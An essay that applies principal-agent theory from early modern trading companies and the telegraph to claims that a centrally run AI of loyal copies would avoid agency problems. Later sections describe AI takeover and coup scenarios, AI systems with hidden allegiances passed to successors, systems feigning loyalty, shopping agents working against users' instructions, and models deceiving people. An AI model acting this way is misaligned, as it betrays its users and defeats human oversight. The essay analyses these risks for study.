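# Would a centrally run AI escape the command problems of distant empires?

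## Why distance weakened command in early modern empires

From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, European rulers and trading companies governed ports, forts and whole provinces that lay months away by sea. They relied on viceroys, merchants and ships' captains who had interests of their own, and when one of these men misbehaved, a year or more could pass before an order about it came back from Europe. Historians and economists have studied this record closely because every employer and government faces a milder form of the same difficulty. Recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a centrally run AI, meaning an AI system whose many running copies take direction from one central process, would avoid both problems. Its messages would arrive almost at once, and its subordinates would all be copies of one model, with no debts to pay or families to enrich. How far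 these writers are right depends on how much of the empires' trouble came from slow communication and how much came from the men they sent abroad.

### Principals and agents

Economists call a person or body on whose behalf others act a *principal*, and anyone who acts for them an *agent*. An agent could be a governor, a captain, or a factor, a trading company's resident merchant overseas. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, found this relationship almost everywhere, including between employer and employee and between the state and the people it governs. The principal-agent problem is the loss a principal suffers because the agent has different aims and knows or does things the principal cannot see.

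Problems arise only when both parts of that definition hold. If the principal could see everything, a selfish agent would do little harm, because the principal could name the act required and check that the agent performed it. Ross observed that the checking is the difficult part. An agent who wanted exactly what the principal wanted would put private knowledge to good use even with nobody watching.

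*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two problems a principal faces, hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the principal sees only an outcome, which depends partly on luck. Arrow's example is a patient who cannot tell whether the doctor has been as diligent as possible. A director in Amsterdam who received a spoiled cargo was in the same position, because a storm and a careless packer leave much the same damage. With hidden information, the principal may see what the agent did but lacks the observation on which the agent acted. Arrow's example is a factory in a planned economy, which knows its own capacity and has reason to understate it so that the planners will set an easier target. A factor who wrote home that local prices had risen could likewise have been misreporting them for his own benefit.

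### How long a message took

Until the 1830s, the East India Company's mail between Britain and India went by sailing ship around Africa. Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, puts the passage at four to six months each way, plus months in port waiting for the right wind, so a reply took a year and sometimes two. An overland route through Mesopotamia and Syria was slightly faster but exposed the mail to bandits and plague.

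The delay that matters for command is the time between an event at the periphery and the arrival there of an order that takes it into account. It consists of two voyages plus the time the centre takes to decide, which could be long. In 1852, when steamships already carried the mail, the governor-general of India, the Marquess of Dalhousie, complained to the company's directors not only about distance but also about the boards, the references home for further information, and the fresh correspondence that each reference set off.

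The letters of the Hudson's Bay Company, which traded for furs in what is now northern Canada from 1670, show how such a delay affected particular decisions. *Covenant Servants* (Stephen, 2009) describes how the company's governing Committee in London promoted James Walker in 1684 to second in command at Port Nelson. The governor there, who had found Walker quarrelsome, sent him home on the ship that brought the news of his promotion. The Committee raised Thomas Phipps's pay in 1682, but within weeks it suspected him of a link to a rival trading venture and wrote ordering his removal. The ship carrying that letter sank, so Phipps stayed at his post. Good reports of him reached London, and in 1685 he took command of Port Nelson. Employees abroad also lacked current news from home. In 1764 a surgeon at the company's Albany post, unaware that the Seven Years War had ended and wages had fallen,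 asked for £48 a year, and the Committee replaced him with a man at £36.

Even over short distances, correspondence could break down. The Royal African Company held the English monopoly on trade with West Africa, including the trade in enslaved people, and ran its affairs on the coast from Cape Coast Castle. According to *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company* (Norton, 2015), the canoe journey there from the company's trading post at Whydah was dangerous and for much of the year impossible. John Carter, the company's agent at Whydah in the 1680s, complained repeatedly that he had no boat of his own for messages. He wanted his superiors' orders, even though they were often awkward, because his standing with local kings and visiting captains depended on his representing the company.

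### What agents did with their freedom

The most common abuse was private trade, in which a company's employees traded for their own profit in markets the company had reserved for itself, often using its ships and warehouses. The largest example was in the Dutch East India Company, which came to have more than twenty thousand people on its payroll. The Dutch Republic had only about 1.5 million inhabitants when, as Adams writes in *Trading States, Trading Places*, it became the first truly global commercial power. *A Colonial Tragedy*, a history of the company, calls the company's own personnel its "formidable competitor". Besides the goods the company allowed its employees to carry, each ship from Asia brought home a fortune in unauthorized goods.

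Some of the money was recorded, because servants sent their savings home through the company. They paid in cash in Asia and received bills that the directors honoured in the Netherlands. *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz, 2008) quotes an estimate that these remittances totalled 237 million guilders over two centuries, 207 million of it in the eighteenth. The Asian goods the company shipped to Europe in that century had an invoice value of 678 million, so the remittances were worth nearly a third as much. The directors could not find out how the senders had made the money.

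Nierstrasz argues that the company and its servants' private fortunes also supported each other. The hope of riches let the company pay low wages for dangerous postings. It used its servants' remittances to finance its own trade before it had to repay them. It also expected senior men to spend their own money on its behalf. The governor of Ceylon helped pay for the yearly embassy to the king of Kandy, and lesser officials settled small problems with their own cash instead of waiting for an answer from Batavia, the company's Asian headquarters, or from Europe.

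The Hudson's Bay Company was stricter and punished dealing in furs with dismissal, loss of wages and seizure of the goods. But the trade was still very tempting. Broyles (1998), in *The Master's Measure*, reports returns of 100 per cent on combs and knives, 300 on beads and shoes, and 400 or more on steels used to strike fire. In 1744 a passenger on Captain George Spurrell's ship watched the Inuit come alongside and trade whalebone, walrus teeth, sealskins and furs for whatever those on board offered. He asked whether the company permitted this. Spurrell kept to the wording of the rule and replied that it did not permit them to send a boat ashore. Twelve years later Spurrell sat on the stockholders' governing committee, and Broyles notes that his superiors seem never to have suspected him.

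### The remedies

The principals expected these problems and tried many remedies. The simplest was to make the job too good to lose. Broyles estimates that a Hudson's Bay captain in the 1720s and 1730s received £72 a year in wages and a gratuity of about £60, as much as the best-paid clergymen and lawyers, for some five months at sea. The gratuity seems to have depended on performance, since William Coats at first received none the year after he lost a ship. New labourers started on low pay that rose each year, and Stephen (2006), in *Masters and Servants*, points out that they therefore had more to lose if they were sent home early for misconduct. *Agency Theory*, Newcastle University's overview of the field, adds that low starting pay with a promise of more deters applicants who do not mean to stay. High pay alone did not guarantee good service. In 1685 the Hudson's Bay Company hired several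 Frenchmen at £30 to £80 a year, when Englishmen at the same post earned £10 to £12, and within two years it was complaining that they refused to travel inland or to do more than anyone else.

Companies also required financial security from their employees. Carter had to deposit £1,000 with the Royal African Company in London before he went to Whydah, though the company also paid him double the usual rate. John Agnew, a surgeon of about nineteen, joined the Hudson's Bay Company in 1776 at £40 a year. If he breached his contract, he would lose all the wages due to him and owe another £80. Employees swore oaths as well. At York Fort on Christmas Eve 1718, every servant swore to do no private trade and to report anyone who did, which made each man an inspector of the others. Some men took the oath seriously enough to resist it. Captain William Bond refused to swear in the 1680s until the company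 threatened to discharge him.

Companies inspected their distant agents' work through written records. According to Norton, the Royal African Company required Carter to send half-yearly and yearly accounts, inventories, regular letters, and bills of lading that clerks could check against deliveries in the West Indies. When the records failed to reveal misconduct, informers sometimes did. A Captain Atwell landed forty enslaved Africans at Barbados to sell on his own account, and the company fined him after his crew reported him. The Dutch also spent heavily on information. *Information Management Across a Dispersed Geography* (Fassotte, 2022) traces this effort through letters between Surat, Batavia and Amsterdam in the late 1640s.

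But somebody still has to decide what a reported fact means, and Norton thinks economists have paid too little attention to this. When his superiors at Cape Coast asked why a storehouse at Agga still needed repair, the factor Richard Thelwall did not dispute that it did. He replied that his men had mended the dwelling house, that poles and thatch for the corn room took time to fetch, and that whoever had complained about him had done so unjustly. His superiors already had a report on the state of the place, but they still had to decide whether the repair was slow because of idleness or only because the materials took time to fetch.

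Sometimes the principal knew about an agent's misconduct and tolerated it. By 1688 the Hudson's Bay Committee had heard from several returning men that George Geyer, its governor at Port Nelson, was hiding beaver skins to ship home for himself. France had just taken the company's posts on James Bay, and Geyer was the most experienced man the company had left. As Stephen recounts, the Committee told Geyer it had heard the complaints and would overlook them, gave him a three-year contract, and then paid him gratuities of £100 in three successive years.

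The Dutch company went further and made part of the private trade legal. From 1743 the governor-general, Van Imhoff, opened much of the trade between Asian ports to the company's servants. His successor, Mossel, thought this gave away too much. He took back some of the privileges and tied what a man could earn to his rank, reasoning that servants who owed their fortunes to the company would have to mind its interests.

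A last approach was to choose men carefully and have them watch over one another. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Joining Up*, the Hudson's Bay Company came to recruit most of its labourers and tradesmen during the eighteenth century from the Orkney Islands, off the north of Scotland, usually on five-year contracts. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, Carlos and Nicholas (1990) list a social structure suited to the company's aims as one of its three means of control, along with employment contracts and accounting and reporting systems. They suggest that hiring Orkneymen may have eased tensions within small groups confined together for years.

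Which of these methods works seems to depend on how the company treats private interest. *Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef, 2017) uses the personnel records of more than half a million seafarers in Dutch East India Company service between 1700 and 1796 to examine what kept men from deserting. Monitoring reduced desertion in periods when the company treated private trade as a market activity under the authority of its hierarchy. When the company put private trade above the hierarchy, social bonds prevented desertion better than monitoring did. However, desertion is unusually easy to detect because the man is gone, so the result applies less directly to a governor who stays at his post and skims money.

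The remedies may have worked overall for the Hudson's Bay Company. *Managing the Manager* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1993) built a principal-agent model of the company, calibrated it on the company's own records, and concluded that agency was a potential problem but that the company had control of its managers. Those records may not reveal much, though, since a man like Spurrell left so little in them. The Royal African Company did much worse. It owed about £150,000 by 1692, and Parliament opened its trade to all English merchants in 1698. Disloyal agents contributed, but Norton also lists costly forts, planters who did not pay their debts, and English interlopers, while the economic historians Ann Carlos and Jamie Kruse blame only the structure of the market. Julia Adams argued in a 1996 article on the decay of control in the Dutch East Indies that the Dutch company kept control of its servants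 while they had nowhere else to turn, and lost it once the rising English company offered them another way to make and move money. If she is right, an agent's loyalty depends partly on what others are offering.

### A small model of command and delegation

The basic choice for a principal in this position is between central command, where the agent reports and the centre decides, and delegation, where the agent decides on the spot. A small model can illustrate this choice, using round numbers that are not estimated from any company's books.

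Suppose that on any day there is one best action for an overseas post, and that a number can represent it, such as the price to offer for cloth or the size of a garrison. As conditions change, the best number moves up or down at random each day. These daily changes are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of s². The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the number the post chooses and the best one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

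Under central command with a delay of D days, an order that arrives today fits the conditions of D days ago. Conditions have since gone through D independent changes, each with variance s². These variances add, so the average squared error is s²D. The centre also lacks local knowledge, meaning what the agent on the spot knows but cannot put into a report. If lacking it adds a loss of k, the total loss under central command is s²D + k.

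Under delegation the agent sees today's conditions and has the local knowledge, so neither cost arises. But the agent aims at a target of his own, which lies a distance b from the principal's. This distance is the divergence, and the loss from it is b², however far away the post may be. The principal should delegate when

b² < s²D + k.

Suppose s² = 1, b² = 9 and k = 2. At a delay of 300 days, a quick exchange between London and India under sail, the loss is 300 + 2 = 302 under central command and 9 under delegation, so the principal delegates. At a delay of half a day, the loss under central command falls to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the principal commands. The losses are equal at a delay of seven days. On these numbers, steamships would not have changed the principal's choice, because Headrick's four to six weeks each way still leaves a delay of at least 56 days. It took the telegraph to bring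 the delay below seven days.

The Committee's indulgence of Geyer looks much more sensible in this light. It knew that his aims diverged from its own and judged, probably correctly, that this would do less harm than running Port Nelson from London. The bonds, oaths and gratuities can also be read as attempts to reduce b, though the model leaves out their expense.

More follows from setting a fairly loyal agent beside a very disloyal one, with the principal choosing the better arrangement each time.

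| | Delay of 300 days | Delay of half a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly loyal agent (b² = 9) | delegate, lose 9 | command, lose 2.5 |
| Very disloyal agent (b² = 400) | command, lose 302 | command, lose 2.5 |

Replacing a disloyal agent with a loyal one reduces the loss by 293 when the link is slow, but by nothing when it is fast, because the centre then makes the decisions itself. Switching from the slow link to the fast one reduces the loss by 299.5 if the agent is disloyal, but by only 6.5 if the agent is loyal. The loss is therefore large only when the link is slow and the agent is disloyal.

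The exception is a principal who misjudges b. Suppose the centre has a link with half a day's delay and believes its agent is almost perfectly loyal, with b² = 1. It will delegate, because 1 is less than 2.5. If b² is actually 400, the centre loses 400, when it would have lost only 2.5 by commanding. Over a 300-day link, the same mistake adds only 98 to the loss, because commanding would have lost 302. Misplaced trust therefore does more harm when the link is fast, because the principal gives up a better alternative. The opposite mistake does the most harm at long range. A principal who suspects a fairly loyal agent and commands from 300 days away loses 302 instead of 9.

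The model favours central command too much in at least one respect. It assumes that the agent reports honestly and obeys orders, and that the centre has time for every report. Thelwall's letter shows how much a report can contain besides facts. If the agent shades every report by b and the centre takes it at face value, the order that comes back is off by b as well as out of date. The loss under command is then b² + s²D + k, which is greater than the loss under delegation at any distance. A centre that knows b can correct for it, but then the agent has a reason to exaggerate more.

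Economists have studied the choice between keeping a decision and delegating it for half a century. Ross analysed payoffs that include the case where an agent guesses the state of the world and his loss is the square of the error. In his 1977 Stanford dissertation, Bengt Holmström studied delegation in which the principal sets limits and the agent chooses freely within them. Holmstrom (1979), on what a principal gains from extra information about an agent's actions, grew out of the same dissertation. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) considers agents who slant their reports. It shows that a principal often does better to delegate a decision than to keep it and rely on what the agent reports, provided their interests diverge little compared with the principal's uncertainty about conditions. In the small model, that uncertainty grows by s² with each day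 of delay.

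## The argument that an AI made of copies has no agency problem

In the small model, a principal loses from delay, missing local knowledge, and agents whose aims differ from its own. Several writers have argued that a centrally run AI could make all three losses far smaller than any trading company did. The argument assembled from their work has four premises.

1. *Messages are nearly instant.* Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines companies of AI workers in which an idea spreads through the whole organisation at once. This shrinks the part of the delay D that the voyages used up.
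2. *The centre can buy attention with computing power.* Patel expects an AI chief executive to oversee as much as its supply of chips allows. This shrinks the rest of D, the time a matter spends waiting for a decision. It may also shrink k, since a centre with attention to spare can take in much longer reports.
3. *Copies share values.* Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, relies on this, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a similar claim about the parts of a single AI. This shrinks b.
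4. *Agents who share the centre's values neither cheat it nor lie to it.* Dai infers this from the shared values. It removes the extra b² that central command costs when agents slant their reports, and with it the expense of inspecting them.

If all four hold, central command costs little more than k, and delegation costs almost nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about shared values. If the fairly loyal human agent, with b² = 9 and k = 2, slants his reports and the centre believes them, the centre loses 9 + 0.5 + 2 = 11.5 by commanding over a link with half a day's delay. It would lose only 9 by delegating, so the fast link gains it nothing. With an agent whose b = 0, the centre loses nothing by delegating, even from 300 days away. On these assumptions, a Dutch director with perfectly loyal factors would have had little need for the telegraph.

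### Loyal parts

Bostrom, a philosopher, asked whether the leader in a race to build advanced AI could keep its lead. A growing company gains economies of scale, but bureaucracy, agency problems and leaked trade secrets reduce these gains. Bostrom argued that an AI might avoid much of this loss because its parts need not have preferences that diverge from those of the whole. It could also pursue secret goals over a long period, since it would have no disgruntled employees whom a rival could hire away or bribe to inform.

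The Royal African Company caught Captain Atwell because his crew reported him. A crew of copies would have no private cargo to hide, and nobody aboard would tell an outsider what the voyage was for. Still, Bostrom wrote only that the parts "need not" have preferences of their own, which is a claim about what is possible. Whether copies of an actual model would be that loyal depends on how people train and use it.

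Dai reached much the same idea by asking why companies stop growing. Coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, so at some size they cancel the gains from getting bigger. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai considers a company whose workers are all AGIs, artificial general intelligences that can do roughly any work a person can. Each is "intent-aligned" to the chief executive, meaning it tries to do what the chief executive wants. Dai thought such a company would escape almost every cost that comes from people wanting different things, including audits, expensive ways of proving one's honesty, and trades that fall through because one side knows more than the other. It could therefore grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything.

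### What shared values leave over

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher summarising the post for a newsletter, found the argument quite compelling, provided that people could align human-level AGI to somebody's intentions. But he objected that using copies would solve only the principal-agent problem, not the difficulties of unequal information.

Dai answered that in economics the two are closely connected, and gave the example of a monopolist. A monopolist who knew the most each buyer would pay could charge a penny less and make every worthwhile sale. Buyers won't reveal that figure because the monopolist would use it against them, so the monopolist sets a price that loses some sales from which both sides would have gained. Copies of one AGI have the same values, or at least much closer values than different humans have, so they can ask each other for the truth.

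In the quarrel over the storehouse at Agga, for example, Richard Thelwall's superiors could have believed his reasons for the delay if he had been a copy that shared their aims. The correspondence would have ended there, although the storehouse would still have needed thatch.

Shah had instead meant that different copies would see different things, and that spreading what each knew across the whole system would take effort. The copies might also differ in competence. Dai had already guessed that Shah might mean this and thought it a much smaller problem. Shah was not so sure. In Shah's experience of large companies, the trouble was that whatever plan the company had was too large and complex for an employee to grasp easily, not that the employee's aims differed from the company's. Even perfectly aligned agents might have to work without understanding the plan, because explaining all of it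 would take too much effort.

Dai replied with what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division runs like a separate company, while a chief executive looks for the rare occasions when coordinating them is worthwhile. With loyal managers, the divisions could also charge one another efficient prices instead of trying to profit at each other's expense. Nobody would have to explain the full plan to everyone, and the combined firm would still be more efficient than its parts were separately.

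Shah thought this also had a drawback, though probably a small one. When separate companies compete, their successes and failures show which of them do the job well, but divisions of one firm survive or fail together. Dai answered that the firm could keep separate accounts for each division and close those that lost money. Shah pointed out that this would not help much if each division had become the only supplier in its field, but was unsure whether that would happen.

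By then Shah had come to think that principal-agent problems were significantly larger than the other costs. A list of firms' inefficiencies that Dai had found changed Shah's mind, because most of them seemed to come from differences in values. Neither had measurements. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had said that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination, and had not answered when Dai asked what the other causes were.

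The small model leaves out the loss that worried Shah, because it has only one post and the agent there knows everything he needs. If the best action at one post depends on what the others are doing, even a perfectly loyal agent who acts alone will sometimes get it wrong. If m is the loss from these mistakes, the total loss from delegating is b² + m. With perfectly loyal copies (b = 0), m = 4 and k = 2, the centre loses 4 by delegating and 2.5 by commanding over a half-day link, so it commands. Over a 300-day link it delegates and loses 4. Loyalty still greatly reduces the loss from distance, but doesn't eliminate it as it did in the small model.

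Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often one part's best action varies with another's. Dai's divisions work well if this is rare, as it may be among fur posts that each deal with their own customers. They would work less well for an army that has to attack in several places on the same day.

The argument also applies only to some forms of AI. Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI might consist of many services, each built for its own task. Shah and Dai agreed that such services would probably have principal-agent problems with one another.

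Shah and Dai disagreed about politics. Shah expected existing laws to keep preventing companies from gaining too much power. Dai thought competition between countries would gradually weaken such limits, since a country that put its whole economy under one AGI might outgrow the rest. Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected, based on theory alone, that central planning would beat markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predictions like Dai's own.

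### A firm with one mind

Patel, who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives the most detailed picture of such an organisation. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee about 200,000 employees. Patel imagines an AI version of Pichai whose copies replace all 30,000 middle managers, and writes that there is no principal-agent problem inside this company. The copies plan every product, review every code change, answer customers and negotiate. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", learns from everything the copies see, sends out specialised versions of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for this central AI alone, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions.

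Patel calls all this casual speculation and puts the chance that it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work at 25 per cent. The firm Patel describes also differs from Dai's organisation, whose divisions mostly run themselves and so need loyalty more than speed. Patel's chief executive wants to be involved in everything, which requires fast messages and enormous attention as well as loyalty. This plan also faces the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is too dispersed for any centre to gather.

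Patel also uses "copy" loosely, to include specialised versions that are "distilled", which usually means that developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model has different weights, so the argument that a copy is loyal because it is the same model does not apply to it. Dai expected an AGI's copies to keep their shared values as they specialised, more easily than the emulated human brains in Carl Shulman's earlier work on "superorganisms" would.

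Even complete internal loyalty would not ensure that such a firm succeeds. Patel, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which for a company is profit and loss. A firm that grows too large may drift from what its customers want, and all its copies may drift together. The Hudson's Bay Committee, by contrast, could hear from returning men who disagreed with the governor at Port Nelson.

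### When the principal is human

These writers do not all have the same principal in mind. Bostrom's passage is about an AI that pursues its own goals, so the AI is the principal and its parts are the agents. Dai's company serves a human chief executive, and Dai also imagines a country whose AGI obeys a "supreme leader". Copies may be loyal to their centre in both cases, but that helps a human only if the centre is loyal to the human.

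Suppose that the central AI's aims differ from its human principal's by a distance B, and that every copy matches the centre exactly, so that b = 0 among the machines. The human still loses B² at every post where a copy acts, because the copies pursue the centre's slightly wrong aims. The human could try to command instead, but the delay between human and AI includes the time a person needs to read and think, and k includes everything in the reports that the person cannot follow. Faster messages between machines would not shorten that time or make the reports easier to follow.

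Patel sees this difficulty in the automated firm. Its AI executives and workers suddenly know everything about the business, which closes the gap in knowledge between managers and staff. The shareholders still know only what they know now, which Patel puts at "roughly nothing". As their knowledge falls further behind that of the AIs running the firm, Patel expects the principal-agent problem between them to intensify.

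Such a gap can arise even if the AI has no money to gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 definition of agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains after both. With AI agents, part of that remaining loss arises because nobody can specify an objective completely. An agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close customers' complaints without resolving them. Another part arises because the agent reads things its principal never sees, such as a seller's web page, and acts on information the principal would have rejected.

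Some AI agents already favour somebody other than the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines personal shopping agents that have access to private information about their users. These agents recommended more expensive products to users who seemed wealthier, even when users told them not to, and the effect was strongest in those cases. Captain Spurrell knew that he was evading a rule, whereas the study does not assume that the agents have intentions, but the user pays more either way.

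Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, go further and argue that AI agents have agency problems even among themselves. An AI supervisor cannot see everything in its subordinates' contexts or read their aims off their weights, and their explanations may leave out the reasoning that led to an action. The supervisor therefore faces both hidden information and hidden action. This much seems right for copies too, since two copies with the same weights can have very different contexts. But hidden information does damage only where aims also differ. As evidence that they do, Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which language models deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them. Those experiments bear most directly on differences in aims between humans and AI, and they do not establish that copies of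 one model would deceive one another.

Agency theory gives only limited help in estimating the gap. Robin Hanson objected to an account of AI risk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano because it seemed to imply enormous agency losses, which nothing in the economic literature would lead us to expect. Christiano replied that ordinary agency losses would be enough for AI systems to gain wealth and influence, and that the greatest harm would come later, if the systems used that wealth and influence in a conflict with humans.

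Most models of agency also leave out what makes the AI case unusual. They assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and they rarely include an agent more intelligent than the principal. But an AI could meet its target by a harmful method that its principal had never thought of. A model in which the principal knows every method excludes that danger by assumption, so it is not evidence that the danger is small.

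*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) identifies a related weakness in the theory of delegation. The classic models, including Dessein's, assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In the small model, the principal lost the most from trusting a disloyal agent when the link was fast. Someone who has read that copies have no agency problem might misplace their trust in the same way.

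### Rulers who no longer need followers

If a human ruler can make the AI loyal, the agency problem between ruler and subordinates may disappear. Other people have reason to fear this, because it would remove a check on the ruler's power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed one leader would not refuse. A plotter would not need to automate a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

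Forethought does not expect such obedience by default, because it expects many people to press for AI systems that follow the law, particularly in the armed forces. But that pressure could fail. In one of its scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during an international crisis and have them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots carry out illegal orders.

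The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have its systems build a hidden allegiance into their successors, which would pass it on until some of them reached the military. The army would think it was the principal, but its AI systems would serve somebody else. A Dutch director whose factor traded on his own account was in a similar position, but the factor held only one post, while an AI workforce derived from a few compromised systems could hold a great many. The plotter may be deceived as well. Forethought notes that a leader might seize power with AI systems that only appear loyal and might later take power for themselves.

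Some of Forethought's remedies would deliberately bring back a version of the ruler's agency problem. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and that AI systems refuse to help with one. A plotter would see a machine that refuses an unlawful order as a disloyal agent, but to the public the ruler is the agent, and the refusal protects the public as principal. Shah's main worry about Dai's argument was similarly that a government might gain so much power through AI that the people no longer controlled it.

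### Conquerors who fought each other

The loyal parts Bostrom describes would help an AI that tried to take power for itself, but the history of conquest suggests that it might manage without them. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes how three small European forces defeated much larger powers while their own side was badly divided.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and no legal authority for the expedition. When a Spanish force twice as large came to arrest him, he left 200 men holding the Aztec emperor hostage, marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers and took the survivors into his own army. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. The conquerors of Peru later fought each other in a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European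 soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. He took Malacca against the orders of a rival conquistador, fought some Portuguese traitors, and eventually lost his position because rivals at home manoeuvred against him.

Conquest does not require freedom from agency problems, and a single sound example would be enough to show this. Cortés was a disloyal agent, yet Spain gained Mexico through him. It is harder to say how much the conquistadors' divisions mattered. Kokotajlo suggests that they "presumably were united in the ways that mattered", but this could explain away any quarrel unless someone specifies those ways in advance. One such way may be that men who deserted one Spaniard generally joined another. The soldiers sent to arrest Cortés, for example, ended up fighting for him rather than for the Aztecs. But Kokotajlo also mentions Portuguese traitors,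 which counts against treating this as a rule.

The other side's divisions may have mattered more. The Incas were fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived, and by the final assault on the Aztec capital Cortés had some 80,000 to 200,000 native allies alongside about 1,000 Spaniards. A quarrelsome force can win if its enemies are even more divided. Loyalty could still be a considerable advantage, but we can't tell how large from three successes, because Kokotajlo does not compare united expeditions with divided ones.

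Critics had pointed to the allies and to disease when the example first came up in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Kokotajlo later replied there that an AI would have human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. Because of disease, Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, at one point limited the lesson to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew that limit after reading three long histories of the conquests. Plague and civil war played no part in Afonso's success.

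Unity is not sufficient either. Kokotajlo attributes the victories mainly to somewhat better technology and to strategic and diplomatic skill, much of it learned from earlier conquests. To test whether the technology alone would have been enough, he imagines that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. They would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. Perfect loyalty to one another would not obviously have changed the outcome, because they would still have lacked a commander who knew how to take an emperor hostage and which of the emperor's subjects were ready to revolt.

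## What happened to imperial control when the telegraph removed the delay

The argument for a centrally run AI starts from almost instant communication. The European empires gained something close to this in the second half of the nineteenth century, when telegraph cables reached ports where orders had taken months to arrive. The governors, envoys and officers overseas remained much the same sort of men. If slow messages had caused most of the trouble with distant agents, unauthorized wars and annexations should have dwindled once officials in the capital could forbid them in time.

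### From months to hours

In 1857 news of the Indian Rebellion took forty days to reach London, even with steamships carrying the mail. Headrick dates the first working telegraph link to 1865, when a land line across the Ottoman Empire met a cable from the Persian Gulf to India. Clerks relayed each telegram many times on the way, and the average message took six days, eight hours and forty-four minutes. A rival line through Prussia, Russia and Persia averaged more than seventeen days. In 1870 the Eastern Telegraph Company completed an undersea route from Britain to Bombay, which cut the time to six hours. By the end of the century most telegrams took one or two hours.

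The table doubles these times to cover both the report and the order, then uses them in the small model with s² = 1 and k = 2, as before. It assumes that the centre decides at once. The loss from delegating to the fairly loyal agent is 9 in every row.

| Link between London and India | One message | Delay | Loss under central command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing ship | about 5 months | 300 days | 302 |
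| Steamship, at its fastest | 4 weeks | 56 days | 58 |
| Land line, 1865 | 6.4 days | 12.7 days | 14.7 |
| Undersea cable, 1870 | 6 hours | half a day | 2.5 |

The overland telegraph line removes three-quarters of the loss that remained under steam, but the principal should still delegate until the cable makes central command the better choice.

The table leaves out the price of a telegram, which was £2 17s for twenty words by the land line. Few of the operators along that line knew English, so they often garbled messages. Nicholls (2009), in *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*, found similar problems in the Foreign Office files on Japan, which a cable reached in 1871. One telegram cost £10 12s 8d. At that price, one a week would have cost more than £550 a year, over a quarter of the £2,000 that the British minister in Japan had earned in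 1860. Officials therefore used as few words as they could, sometimes too few for the reader to follow. They also put messages into cipher, and operators made more mistakes with nonsense words than with ordinary ones. The cable greatly reduced the delay D, but it reduced k, the loss from lacking local knowledge, much less, because an agent could not afford to explain much in a telegram.

### Conquests that nobody at home had ordered

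The broadest evidence on how the telegraph affected imperial control comes from the political scientist Nicholas Anderson. *Push and Pull on the Periphery* (Anderson 2022) reported that people on the spot had begun nearly a quarter of the great powers' territorial expansions without authorization from the centre. The data, set out in his book *Inadvertent Expansion*, cover nine great powers from 1816 to 2014.

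Anderson's data cover successful, coercive acquisitions of foreign territory that was inhabited or claimed by somebody else and that the expanding state meant to keep. This excludes purchases such as Alaska, temporary occupations and failed invasions. Anderson found 258 cases. He coded an expansion as intentional if a head of government or a foreign, defence or colonial minister had approved it in advance. He coded it as inadvertent, meaning unauthorized, if a primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that none of them had, though three cases rest on less evidence. He could classify 251 cases, of which 55, or 22 per cent, were unauthorized. They range from Tahiti, which France annexed in 1842, to Manchuria, which had 30 million people.

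Anderson then asked whether the territory had a station on the global telegraph network when the great power took it.

| | Unauthorized | Authorized | Share unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No telegraph station | 45 | 75 | 38% |
| Telegraph station | 10 | 121 | 8% |

The telegraph spread as the century went on and reached nearby places first, so this gap might only reflect differences in date or distance. Anderson's regression controls for both, and for whether the seizure was part of a wider war, the power's strength and form of government, and how well its state gathered information. With these controls, a telegraph station is still associated with a 23-percentage-point lower chance that an expansion was unauthorized. Once the regression includes the telegraph, distance in kilometres has no detectable association with unauthorized expansion. If the regression is right, remote places were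 hard to control mainly because messages took so long to reach them.

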